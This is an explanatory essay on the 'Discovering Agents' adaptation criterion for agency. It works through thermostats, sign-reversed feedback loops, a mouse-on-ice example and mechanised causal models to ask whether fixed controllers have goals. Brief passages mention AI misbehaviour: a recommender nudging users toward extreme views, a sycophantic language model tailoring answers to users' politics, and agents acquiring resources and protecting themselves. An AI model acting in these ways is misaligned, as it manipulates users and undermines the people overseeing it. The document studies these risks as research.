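# Adaptation criteria for agency, and whether fixed controllers have goals

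## What does a feedback controller do when its actions have the opposite effect?

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats, cruise controls and rocket steering systems all work this way. It is natural to say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, but philosophers disagree about whether this is ever literally true of so simple a machine. AI researchers face a practical version of this question when they ask whether a trained system that misbehaves is pursuing the wrong goal, or any goal at all.

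*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy, roughly their rule for acting, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The thermostat is one of its borderline cases. If the heater were changed so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so the paper concludes that it is not an agent. To judge that conclusion, it helps to know exactly what the thermostat does once the heater cools the room, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

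### The loop and its arithmetic

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, starts with a household furnace. A sensor reads the room temperature, and the controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, the temperature on the dial, to get the error. The controller opens or closes the furnace's gas valve depending on the error, the furnace warms the house, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. The controller acts on the furnace and the room together, which engineers call the controlled process, or the plant.

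The simplest rule to calculate with is proportional control. In the notation of UC Santa Barbara's *Feedback Controllers*, a set of lecture slides, the controller's output is a constant plus a gain times the error. Drop the constant, write k for the gain, and suppose that the room is at 16 degrees with a setpoint of 20. The error is 4, and with k = 0.5 the controller sends a command of 2. Now let b stand for the number of degrees by which one unit of command moves the room. If b = 1, the room warms by 2 degrees and the error falls to 2. Ignoring heat lost through the walls, the room moves by b × k × error at every step, so that

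new error = (1 − bk) × old error.

With k = 0.5 and b = 1, the multiplier is 0.5, and the error halves at each step. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools in response to the same command, then b = −1, the multiplier becomes 1.5, and the error grows by half at each step.

| Step | Room (b = 1) | Error | Room (b = −1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
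| 2 | 19 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 13.5 |

The controller uses the same formula in both halves of the table. In the right-hand half, each command makes the room colder, which increases the error, which in turn increases the next command. This is positive feedback. VisSim's *Air to open/close valves and direction of control action*, a page from a process-control course, lists a wrong direction of action as the first thing to check when a loop will not settle. If b is negative, every positive k gives a multiplier above 1, so reducing k makes the error grow more slowly but does not stop it from growing. With k = 0.1, for example, the multiplier is 1.1.

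A negative k would also work. With k = −0.5 and b = −1, the two minus signs cancel, and the error halves again. So the correct sign for a controller depends on the system it controls, and a sign reversal is a mismatch between two parts that might each work well in another loop. VisSim gives the example of a tank of liquid. A controller can hold the level by adjusting an outlet valve, which must open as the level rises, or an inlet valve, which must close. Both arrangements work equally well, and commercial controllers have a switch to choose between them. An engineer answering a reader in Control Global's *Controllers* advises following the entire loop, from the sensor through the controller to the valve, to make sure that the overall feedback is negative.

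Most domestic thermostats use a cruder rule than the proportional one. According to lecture notes from the University of Exeter, the heater runs at full power below the setpoint and switches off above it, with a small gap between the two switching points so that noise does not repeatedly turn it on and off. If the heater is replaced with a machine that cools, the thermostat turns the machine on below the setpoint, the room gets colder, and the temperature never rises enough to turn it off. The machine runs continuously, and the room cools until the heat leaking in matches the heat the machine can remove. If the room starts above the setpoint, the fault may not show for a while because the thermostat leaves the machine off. On a cold day, the room then drifts below the 20-degree setpoint and the machine starts running continuously.

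A thermostat with the wrong setting can make a heat pump heat a house when it should cool it. A heat pump contains a reversing valve, which sends refrigerant one way to heat and the other way to cool, and manufacturers differ on whether the valve needs power for heating or for cooling. *Self-healing thermostat heat pump reversing valve setting* (2019), a US patent, describes a homeowner who installs a new thermostat with the wrong valve setting, sets it to cool the house to 62 degrees Fahrenheit and leaves. The system heats the house instead, the thermostat keeps calling for cooling, and the homeowner returns to find the house at 102 degrees. The example is hypothetical, but the fault is common enough that Google's *Troubleshoot heat pump issues* has instructions for owners whose heating and cooling are reversed. The patent proposes a thermostat that checks which way the temperature moved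 and corrects its setting.

In November 2020, a European Vega rocket lost two satellites after its upper stage ignited. According to ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020), workers had connected the control lines of the steering actuators the wrong way round, which inverted the steering commands. SpaceNews reported that the steering reached its maximum setting within 10 seconds and that the stage began to tumble. A proportional loop with a reversed sign should drive its actuator to the limit in this way.

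### Open windows and reversed heaters

Feedback exists to cope with change, but it fails completely when a small change reverses the effect of the controller's actions. It fails because the change is in the link between action and effect, which the controller relies on to correct errors.

Suppose the heater works normally and someone opens a window, which cools the room by 1 degree per step. Engineers call this a disturbance. Without a controller, the simplified room would be 1 degree too cold, then 2, then 3. With the controller from the table, and starting at the setpoint, the errors are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2 but never passing it. The room stays 2 degrees short because a purely proportional controller needs some error to send any command. The slides from UC Santa Barbara explain how adding up the error over time removes this shortfall. The controller has no information about windows,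 but its response to the cold works because the heater still warms the room.

The loop can also work when the size of the heater's effect changes a good deal. If the heater weakens to b = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.75 and the error still shrinks. If it strengthens to b = 3, the multiplier is −0.5, and the room overshoots and then settles. The loop fails only when the product bk leaves the range between 0 and 2. Above 2, the room swings between too hot and too cold by growing amounts, and below 0, its temperature runs away in one direction. This tolerance is a large part of why engineers use feedback. In a worked example by Pearson, a 1 per cent hill slows a car without feedback by 5 miles per hour, and feedback makes the car's speed 101 times less sensitive to the hill. So "the effects of its actions changed" is slightly too broad a description of what defeats a fixed controller, because the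 controller still works after a modest change in strength but fails at any strength if the sign changes.

Causal models, the tool that Kenton and colleagues use, give a compact way to state the difference. A causal model has a variable for each quantity of interest, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. For the thermostat, arrows run from the room's temperature to the reading, from the reading and the setpoint to the command, and from the command and the window to the room's temperature a moment later. An intervention sets a variable from outside, bypassing its usual causes. The textbook from Pearson repeats a story about a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer's reading below 300 degrees and held the thermometer under a cold tap. The batch went on heating because he had intervened on the reading,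 and the arrow runs from the batch's temperature to the reading, not back.

Opening a window is a plain intervention because it gives one variable a new value and leaves every dependence unchanged. Reversing the heater instead changes how temperature depends on the command. The arrow from command to temperature remains, but a larger command now produces less heat. Kenton and colleagues call replacing one dependence with another a soft intervention, and their test for agency depends on how a system responds to such changes.

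The arrows also help to distinguish a reversed effect from faults in other links of the loop that look the same from outside. Japan's X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up in March 2016 after its control system made it spin. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the trouble began with a measurement error. The control system estimated that the satellite was turning at about 21.7 degrees an hour when it was not turning at all, and the reaction wheels, working normally, made it rotate by trying to cancel this nonexistent motion. Later the system switched to its thrusters, and JAXA estimates that inappropriate control parameters made them fire in an unexpected direction and speed up the spin. This second fault was in the controller's own settings.

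A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The on/off thermostat's policy is "on below the setpoint, off above it". A fixed controller is one whose policy stays the same when the effects of its actions change, even if its actions become different. For example, a thermostat that cycles its machine on and off in a normal room may leave it running for hours in a reversed room, where switching it on lowers the temperature, but the policy is the same in both rooms.

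In AI, the comparable term is a frozen policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's parameters according to the reward its behaviour receives, producing a policy far more complicated than a thermostat's. The policy is frozen when training stops and the parameters no longer change. Kenton and colleagues put the typical frozen policy in the same class as the thermostat because it would not adapt without retraining. How well the comparison holds for a particular trained system depends on what it can do without changing its parameters, since fixed parameters can still encode a rule that takes past observations into account.

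### Three verdicts on the same thermostat

Nobody disputes the physics of the reversed thermostat. The dispute is over how to describe it, and at least three descriptions are available.

*Capability failure* is the verdict that the thermostat has the intended goal, 20 degrees, but lacks the means to reach it. This verdict is supported by the fact that the setpoint still works as before inside the device, so turning up the dial makes the thermostat call for heat over a wider range of temperatures. If somebody restores the heater, the room returns to 20 degrees without any change to the thermostat. On this view, only the connection between calling for heat and getting it has been lost, and the thermostat cannot detect the loss.

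Calling the thermostat *misdirected* means that it pursues a goal, but a different one from the goal its makers intended. The argument for this view compares it with a controller built to drive a room away from 20 degrees, with k = −0.5 and a normal heater. The product bk is −0.5, as it was for the ordinary controller with the reversed heater, and the errors run 4, 6, 9, 13.5. Someone who saw only the temperature record could not tell the two apart. But the controller built to drive the room away from 20 calls for cooling, while the ordinary one calls for heat and would bring the room back to 20 if its heater were repaired. That seems to me to count heavily against calling the ordinary thermostat misdirected. The comparison still shows a risk in inferring goals from outcomes, because the same record can fit opposite aims equally well if the observer is wrong about what the actions do.

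The *goalless* verdict is that the thermostat has no goal. The rule "on below 20" never depended on what turning the machine on would do. It suited the old heater because a designer chose it to suit, and it does not suit the new one. This verdict is the nearest to Kenton and colleagues' position, but they directly say only that the thermostat is not an agent. Concluding that it is goalless requires the further premise that only agents have goals. The verdict also applies to the past. If the thermostat has no goal in the reversed room, it had none when it kept the house comfortable, since its policy was the same then.

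The choice between these verdicts matters because each calls for a different repair. Someone who diagnoses a capability failure leaves the target alone and either restores the heater or gives the controller a way to find out whether its commands warm or cool the room. Someone who diagnoses misdirection changes the target, but that repair fails for this thermostat because no constant setpoint makes the reversed loop settle. For example, if the room is at 16 degrees and the setpoint is lowered to 12, the error is −4, the command is −2, and the reversed heater warms the room to 18. The temperature then rises to 21, then 25.5, and keeps climbing.

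If the thermostat has no goal, there is nothing inside it to correct or inform, so investigators look instead at how the parts fit together and who was responsible for that. The Vega investigation took this approach. ESA reported that the cause was not a flaw in the qualification of the design, and the investigators recommended extra inspections and tests, along with changes to manufacturing, integration and acceptance. This doesn't prove that the rocket's controller had no goal, since someone who called the loss a capability failure would also want the cables connected correctly. But it shows that engineers can explain a sign reversal and prevent another without settling whether the controller has a goal.

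For a household thermostat, the repair may be to flip one setting, whichever verdict the owner prefers. For a trained policy, the two verdicts call for different repairs, with very different costs. Capability failure suggests that the policy needs more training in the changed conditions or better information about them. Misdirection suggests that training instilled the wrong objective, in which case greater competence could make matters worse. The verdicts also differ in the danger they imply. Kenton and colleagues want to detect agents partly because a system that competently pursues a goal may also acquire resources and protect itself to achieve it. The reversed thermostat will freeze the house, but it won't try to prevent the owner from switching it off.

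## How does the adaptation criterion decide whether a system is an agent?

Kenton and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that agents are systems moved by reasons. For example, a firm charges a certain price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe did not come to be that size because of its effect on the water.

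The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This generalises a difference between the firm and the rock that their results don't show, since each does as well as possible at something. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. The rock would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe, and the water would run past it. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues that shares several authors with the paper, gives the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green and probably wouldn't bother if his grass needed no water.

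The one-sentence definition doesn't specify how a system finds out that its actions have new effects, or how to tell whether its policy changed for a reason. The paper's smallest example shows how the formal version handles both.

### A mouse on ice

A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

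A mouse that goes right can find the cheese in two ways. It can arrive on the right with the cheese there, or slip to the left with the cheese there instead. The probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25, the mouse will usually end up on the side it didn't choose. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and a mouse that adapts will switch to going left.

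| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |

The change from the first row to the second reverses a sign, as when a heater starts to cool. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Reversing the ice or moving the cheese flips the sign of one factor, and so flips the better choice. Doing both leaves the better choice unchanged, just as a controller with a negative gain works well on a heater that cools.

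Suppose a second mouse always goes right, regardless of the ice and the cheese. In the first row of the table, it behaves just like the adapting mouse and finds as much cheese. In the second row, it still goes right, and its success rate falls to 0.30. Like the rock, this mouse does not adapt, but we can see that only when the ice changes.

In the last row, p falls only to 0.60, so right is still the better choice and even a perfectly adaptive mouse will keep its policy. An experimenter who tried only mild changes like this one would conclude that neither mouse could adapt. A system that keeps its policy has therefore failed the test only if the change made another policy better.

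### Turning the rules of the world into variables

In an ordinary causal model of the mouse, its choice D affects its position X, which affects the utility U. The slip probability, the cheese probability and the mouse's rule for choosing are not variables in this model. They describe how the variables depend on each other, so the model has no arrow that could show the rule responding to the ice.

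Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. X's mechanism variable is the ice (the value of p), U's is the value of q, and D's is the mouse's policy. The ordinary variables are called object-level variables, and a model with both kinds is called a mechanised causal model. The scheme is a variant of one that Hammond, Fox and colleagues devised in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) to show how players' strategies depend on each other and on the rules of the game.

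An experimenter can intervene at two levels. Placing the mouse in the left-hand square is an intervention on the object-level variable X, because it changes the mouse's position but not the ice. Making the ice more slippery is a mechanism intervention, because it changes how the mouse's position depends on its choice.

Arrows can also run from one mechanism variable to another, and the definition of an agent depends on these arrows. An arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy means that changing the ice changes the policy. Researchers who use causal models in machine learning often assume that there are no such arrows. The standard example is air temperature, which depends on altitude by the same physical law in every country, even though altitudes differ between countries. Kenton and colleagues argue that this assumption fails wherever agents are involved, because an agent's policy depends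 on how the things it affects work. They also allow mechanism arrows to form loops, though object-level arrows may not. For instance, two competing firms might each set a pricing rule in response to the other's.

An arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy is shorthand for learning from earlier rounds, though it may look as if it runs backwards because the choice comes before the slip. Kenton and colleagues show this with a gambler who plays the same machine twice. In the first round, the odds affect the prize, and the prize affects the rule that the gambler uses in the second round. All these arrows run forward in time. Leaving out the first round's choice and prize leaves a direct arrow from the odds to the later rule. Merging the odds of both rounds into one variable, and the rules of both rounds into another, then gives an arrow from "the odds" to "the rule". Tom Everitt, one of the authors,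 told a reader of the group's online summary that they should perhaps have highlighted this derivation much more.

### A change that the mouse can learn about

Repeated rounds also give a practical way to distinguish the two levels of intervention. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse in the grid many times, and the mouse can revise its policy only between runs. In a mechanism intervention, the experimenter changes the ice on every run and records the mouse's policy once it has settled. In an object-level intervention, the experimenter changes a variable in a single run after that point, when the mouse can no longer revise its policy in response.

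Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. A pre-policy intervention happens before the players choose their policies, so they can take it into account. A post-policy intervention happens afterwards, and the players keep their policies even if those no longer make sense.

Only a pre-policy change, one made before the system settles on a policy, can test for agency. If the adapting mouse has already settled on going right and someone replaces the ice overnight for a single run, it will still go right and have a 0.30 chance of finding the cheese. The stuck mouse will also go right, with the same chance. This experiment cannot distinguish the two mice because the adapting mouse had no opportunity to do anything different. A system that fails to respond to a change it had no means of detecting has not yet failed the test, which is why the definition requires that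 the firm "found out" about its customers.

A system can learn of one change and miss another. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to such cases, in which each agent decides based on the interventions it can see. Suppose an experimenter reverses the ice and moves the cheese, so that p = 0.25 and q = 0.1. The mouse learns only about the ice, so it adapts by going left and finds the cheese 30% of the time, while the stuck mouse still goes right and finds it 70% of the time. The criterion tests whether a system responds to what it was able to learn, and success is at best a rough sign of that.

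It is easy to say when a mouse that learns only between runs has had a chance to adapt. A system that can change its approach halfway through a run is a harder case, and people disagree about which of its parts count as its policy.

### Which mechanisms respond to which?

The paper's Algorithm 1 finds the arrows by experiment. Kenton and colleagues call its basic step leave-one-out causal discovery. To test whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first, and checks whether the second's distribution changes. If it does under any combination of fixed values, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables. The mouse model has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 pairs to test.

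To test whether the mouse's policy responds to the ice, the experimenter holds the cheese rule at q = 0.9 and lets the mouse learn under different values of p. The mouse learns to go right when p = 0.75 and left when p = 0.25, so the algorithm draws an arrow from the ice to the policy. With q = 0.5, both directions would have been equally good on any ice and no response would have appeared, so the algorithm has to try many combinations of settings. A similar experiment with the cheese gives an arrow from the cheese rule to the policy. For the stuck mouse, no combination produces a response, so its policy receives no arrow from the ice or the cheese rule.

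Holding everything else fixed separates direct responses from indirect ones. In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. If engineers change what the actions do and retrain both components, both end up with new rules. But if they hold the critic's rule fixed, the actor's rule does not change, because its best rule is still to follow the critic. The algorithm therefore draws an arrow from the workings of the environment to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the environment to the actor's rule.

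Running the algorithm in practice would take a lot of computation. Kenton guessed, in reply to a reader, that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he hadn't considered it in great detail. The number of pairs of variables does grow that way, but the algorithm as written also goes through every combination of values for the variables held fixed, and the number of those combinations grows exponentially. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient discovery methods exist, though these usually require further assumptions. Everitt replied to a similar worry that the paper's main value does not lie in running the algorithm. He thinks it is enough that someone could in principle run the experiment, because that possibility can ground our thinking about what an agent is.

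### Responses that happen for a reason

An arrow into the mouse's policy shows that the policy responds to something, but not what the mouse wants or whether it responds because it wants anything. Kenton and colleagues separate these cases by disconnecting parts of the model from each other and checking which responses remain.

To make a cut, the experimenter changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. The paper calls this a structural mechanism intervention. For example, if the experimenter hands out cheese by coin toss, regardless of where the mouse is, U no longer depends on X. The cut has to be a mechanism intervention so that the mouse can learn about it.

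Let W and V be two object-level variables, and suppose that there is an arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism. This arrow is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism under at least one set of cuts that stops W from affecting anything else in the model.
2. V's mechanism does not respond to changes in W's mechanism under any set of cuts that stops V from affecting anything else in the model.

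Meeting the first condition is evidence that W matters for its own sake. The mouse's position fails this condition because, once a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, it gains nothing from being in one square rather than another, so it stops adjusting its policy to the ice. Its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. The utility U passes automatically because nothing in the model is downstream of it.

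Meeting the second condition is evidence that V responds because of its effects. Suppose the experimenter carries the mouse to a square chosen by coin toss, whichever way it wanted to go. Moving the cheese now gives the mouse no reason to choose differently, so its policy stops responding. The arrow from the cheese rule to the policy therefore meets both conditions and is terminal.

A made-up case shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose very cold ice numbs the mouse's legs on one side, so that it always turns left on such ice. Its policy would respond to the ice even when the cheese no longer depended on position, so by the first condition alone, the mouse would seem to value position for its own sake. But the mouse would also turn left if the experimenter was going to carry it somewhere at random, so its response has nothing to do with the consequences of turning left, and the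 second condition rules the arrow out.

Under the formal definition of this condition, if V is a decision, its mechanism stops responding once V has no downstream effect. The paper's informal description, which tests whether the mechanism "still responds", could be misread to mean that it should keep responding. Roman Leventov pointed this out in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary and suggested a rewording that agrees with the formal definition.

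Algorithm 2 then identifies the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of it. Every other variable is a chance variable, meaning that it simply follows from its causes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities. For the adapting mouse, the only terminal edge runs from U's mechanism to D's. The algorithm therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable, and finds one agent, which chooses a direction to get cheese.

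The stuck mouse has no terminal edges, so the algorithm returns an ordinary causal model in which D leads to X and X leads to U, and none of the three is a decision or a utility. Since the algorithm finds utilities only through the decisions that respond to them, it cannot return a goal without an agent. This bears on whether the fixed thermostat has a goal.

### What the labels are for

For the actor and critic, the algorithms find two agents with different utilities. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates, and the actor's is the critic's estimate for the action it takes. Kenton and colleagues use this result to answer Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had privately raised the worry in 2019 that someone could draw a reasonable-looking diagram of the same system with the critic as its only agent. The standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system is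 not trying to influence its environment or its reward, which is plainly wrong. The mistake is to treat the actor as passive. The experiments would have exposed this, because the actor's rule changes in response to the critic's rule to get a high estimate.

Their other main application is content recommendation. A recommender system might learn to nudge users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. Everitt and others had earlier proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. They argued that the system would then have no incentive to change those opinions.

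Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model of the user comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, as is common, then a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and through it the system's policy. This creates a chain of arrows from the way people's opinions shift to the policy that is shifting them, which Kenton and colleagues say can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on the user. If the predictions came from a procedure that did not depend on people's reactions, the chain would be broken and the original argument could hold. An ordinary diagram looks the same in both cases because it has no mechanism variables.

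### The theorem and its five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 gives the right answer under five assumptions. In plain words:

1. The agents are separable. Draw a line from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected group must then contain the decisions and utilities of a single agent, with at least one of each.
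2. Every agent does the best it can in every situation it might face, given what the other agents do and after any mechanism intervention.
3. When two policies are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same order.
4. No mechanism has an incoming terminal edge unless it belongs to a decision.
5. Experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way they choose.

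If a system of agents satisfies all five, the two algorithms find the right arrows, label every decision and utility correctly, and assign each to the right agent.

The proof that the algorithm finds every decision uses a sign reversal. Take a decision with two options, 0 and 1, and a utility that it can affect. Using the fifth assumption, the experimenter arranges the model so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives a utility of 0. The agent maximizes utility, so it chooses 1. The experimenter then inverts the link so that only 0 gives a utility of 1, and the agent switches. This produces an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the policy. Finally, the experimenter cuts the decision off from everything downstream. All policies are now equally good, and the agent does not switch because it breaks ties in a fixed order. The arrow therefore meets both conditions for a terminal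 edge. Without the rule about ties, a mouse might change direction whenever the cheese moved, even when its choice made no difference, and the algorithm would then wrongly discard the edge.

The proof that nothing else gets labelled a decision is much shorter because it appeals directly to the fourth assumption. It therefore comes close to assuming what we most want to know. If a physical process had a mechanism that responded in the pattern of a terminal edge, the theorem would not apply, so it could not show that the process was an agent. The theorem is best read as a consistency check. It shows that the procedure correctly distinguishes ideal players from passive parts when a system consists only of these. The case for treating the same pattern as a mark of agency outside such models still rests on the argument about reasons, illustrated by the firm and the rock.

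Kenton and colleagues need much weaker conditions if the aim is only to avoid missing a decision. The model must include the agent's utility, or a variable on the way to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. There must also be a mechanism intervention that changes the agent's best policy, and experimenters must carry it out in a way that lets the policy respond. The algorithm then finds the decisions, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

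Real systems rarely do the best they can in every situation, so MacDermott and colleagues describe the refined conditions as necessary and sufficient for ideal game-theoretic players. Otherwise, they say, adaptation comes in degrees. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts and how well it performs after the intervention compared with before. By the performance measure, an ideal mouse on the reversed ice keeps its success rate of 0.70, while the stuck mouse drops to 0.30. A mouse that learned to go left only half the time would have a success rate of 0.50. The yes-or-no criterion would count this mouse as adapting because its policy changed, even though it recovered only half of what it had lost.

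Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption less benign than the others and give two cases in which it fails. In the first case, an assistance game, a robot and a human share a utility, and the robot helps the human satisfy preferences that it cannot observe directly. The algorithm groups all their decisions together and reports one agent instead of two. In the second case, one player's choice can affect that player's utility only through the way a second player's policy responds to it. The algorithm misses the first player and labels its choice a matter of chance. Kenton and colleagues believe that the arrows between mechanisms are right in both cases, and that the errors arise when Algorithm 2 uses those arrows to identify agents.

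### The choice of variables

The paper came out in 2022, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a version of it in 2023. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the one-sentence definition unchanged but qualifies the claim about the algorithm, which now discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The variables are a restriction because someone has to supply them before the algorithms can run, and different choices can give different labels.

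Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer as an example. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. If a modeller includes all three as variables, the criterion classifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop interpreted blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the criterion classifies the thermometer itself as the decision, because a different scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, getting the right kind of thermometer becomes the utility.

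None of these models is mistaken. In the second one, "decision" refers to somebody's choice to make this kind of thermometer, so the model doesn't imply that the instrument on the wall makes decisions. But the example does show that the criterion can't determine whether a system is an agent until someone specifies the variables, including what counts as the system's policy and what can change it. Kenton expected that merging variables would not usually affect whether the algorithm finds any agency, though it can change how many agents there are and which variables count as decisions or utilities. He said he had no results on this yet.

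## Does a fixed thermostat have a goal under this criterion?

Kenton and colleagues write that an existing thermostat will not adapt to a heater that cools, "and is therefore not an agent by our account". They don't draw a graph for the thermostat or say outright whether it has a goal. Running their algorithms on the thermostat makes both questions clearer.

### The thermostat's graph

We can divide an on/off thermostat's work on a cold day into short rounds. In each round, the sensor takes a reading, the thermostat sends a command to the heater, and the room reaches a new temperature, which affects how comfortable the residents are. The rounds separate the temperature the sensor reads from the temperature the command produces, because the object-level arrows must not form a loop.

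Suppose the setpoint is 20 degrees and each round begins with the room at 18 or 22. The room loses 2 degrees to the outside during the round, and the heater adds 4 if it is on. The residents are most comfortable at 20. The rule "on when cold, off when warm" brings the room to exactly 20 from either starting point, so no other rule could do better.

The experimenter can reverse the heater so that it removes 4 degrees when it is on. Starting from 18 degrees, the thermostat's rule then takes the room to 12, while leaving the heater off would have taken it only to 16. The experimenter can also change the residents' preferences so that they are happier the further the room is from 20. Such a preference would be strange, but the test needs changes that make a different rule better.

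| Heater | Residents prefer | Best command at 18 | Best command at 22 | Thermostat's commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warms | near 20 | on | off | on, off |
| cools | near 20 | off | off | on, off |
| warms | far from 20 | off | on | on, off |
| cools | far from 20 | on | on | on, off |

Each row has a different best rule, but the thermostat uses the same one throughout. More rounds make no difference, because the device keeps no record of earlier ones.

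The model has eight variables, four object-level and four mechanisms, so Algorithm 1 has 56 ordered pairs to test. It finds the ordinary arrows, such as the one from command to temperature, and the arrow from each mechanism to the variable it governs. The command's mechanism is the thermostat's rule, which doesn't respond when the experimenter changes the heater or the residents' tastes, or when more of the rounds begin cold. If we assume the other mechanisms don't respond to each other either, the algorithm finds no arrows between mechanisms.

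Without arrows between mechanisms there are no terminal edges, so Algorithm 2 labels all four variables as chance variables. It likewise finds no decision or utility for the stuck mouse. Kenton and colleagues give an example of this result under the heading "Zero agents", in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the algorithms return an ordinary causal model.

Although the residents presumably care a great deal about comfort, it is a chance variable here because they don't do anything in the model. If a resident could turn the dial between rounds, the rule would change with the residents' tastes and the algorithms would find a decision, but that decision would belong to the thermostat and the resident together. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the thermostat as an agent when they include the designers who would have built it differently.

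### The same verdict in a warm room

Under this criterion, the thermostat has no goal even before the heater is reversed. Whether the heater warms or cools is a value of the temperature's mechanism variable, so the same graph covers every row of the table. The missing arrow means that the thermostat would keep its rule if the heater were different, which is also true when the heater is working and the room is at 20 degrees.

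Under this criterion, a working thermostat has no goal. Anyone who finds that absurd should object to the criterion itself, not just to its implications for broken heating systems.

The criterion also does not imply that the thermostat acquired a wrong goal. It would imply this about an ideal self-correcting thermostat that learns which way its commands move the room's temperature and picks whichever rule keeps the temperature nearest to 20. If its commands make no difference to the temperature, it uses a default rule. This device would change its rule when the experimenter reverses the heater, even if a coin toss decided the residents' comfort. If the experimenter disconnects the heater, it stops adjusting. The algorithms therefore label its command a decision and the temperature a utility.

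But it wouldn't respond to a change in the residents' tastes. If they came to prefer a much warmer or cooler room, it would keep finding ways to hold the room near 20, and we could fairly call it misdirected. The criterion can support that judgment only for a system that adapts. An ordinary thermostat doesn't adapt, so the criterion gives no grounds for saying that it pursues either the right temperature or a wrong one.

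### From no agency to no goal

Within the formalism, a system that is not an agent has no goal, because Algorithm 2 finds utilities only through decisions. But this follows from how the algorithm assigns labels, so concluding that the thermostat has no goal in the ordinary sense requires the further premise that only agents have goals.

MacDermott and colleagues come close to adopting this premise. They interpret agency as goal-directedness and suggest that we can identify a system's goal by the mechanism interventions it adapts to. For example, a sycophantic language model that changes its answers to suit the user's politics might have the goal of pleasing the user. A system that adapts to no mechanism intervention would then have no goal. But the same essay treats agency as a matter of degree and ranks a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. Under this ranking, the thermostat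 could score zero for adaptation and still score something on other dimensions, since it has a choice of heater outputs and its choice affects the room. It would then be very slightly goal-directed if adaptation is one ingredient among several, but not at all if adaptation is a requirement.

Other researchers deny that the thermostat is an agent without denying that it has a goal. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adopt the definition from Kenton and colleagues and divide it into three conditions. A system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat because it can't adapt. Yet in their table of examples they credit it with the simplest form of action generation, which by their own definition requires an objective. *When Intelligence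 Becomes Agency* (2026) treats the setpoint as a "minimal mandate" but classifies the thermostat as a delegated system rather than a delegated agent, partly because it only compares the temperature with the setpoint and can't weigh what the difference means in the situation.

Neither work shows that the thermostat has a goal of its own. An objective or a mandate can come from somebody else, and Miehling and colleagues state that their kind of agency concerns the choice of means to a specified goal. But both works show that someone can deny that the thermostat is an agent and still find it useful to talk about its target.

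### Aiming at warmth and merely producing it

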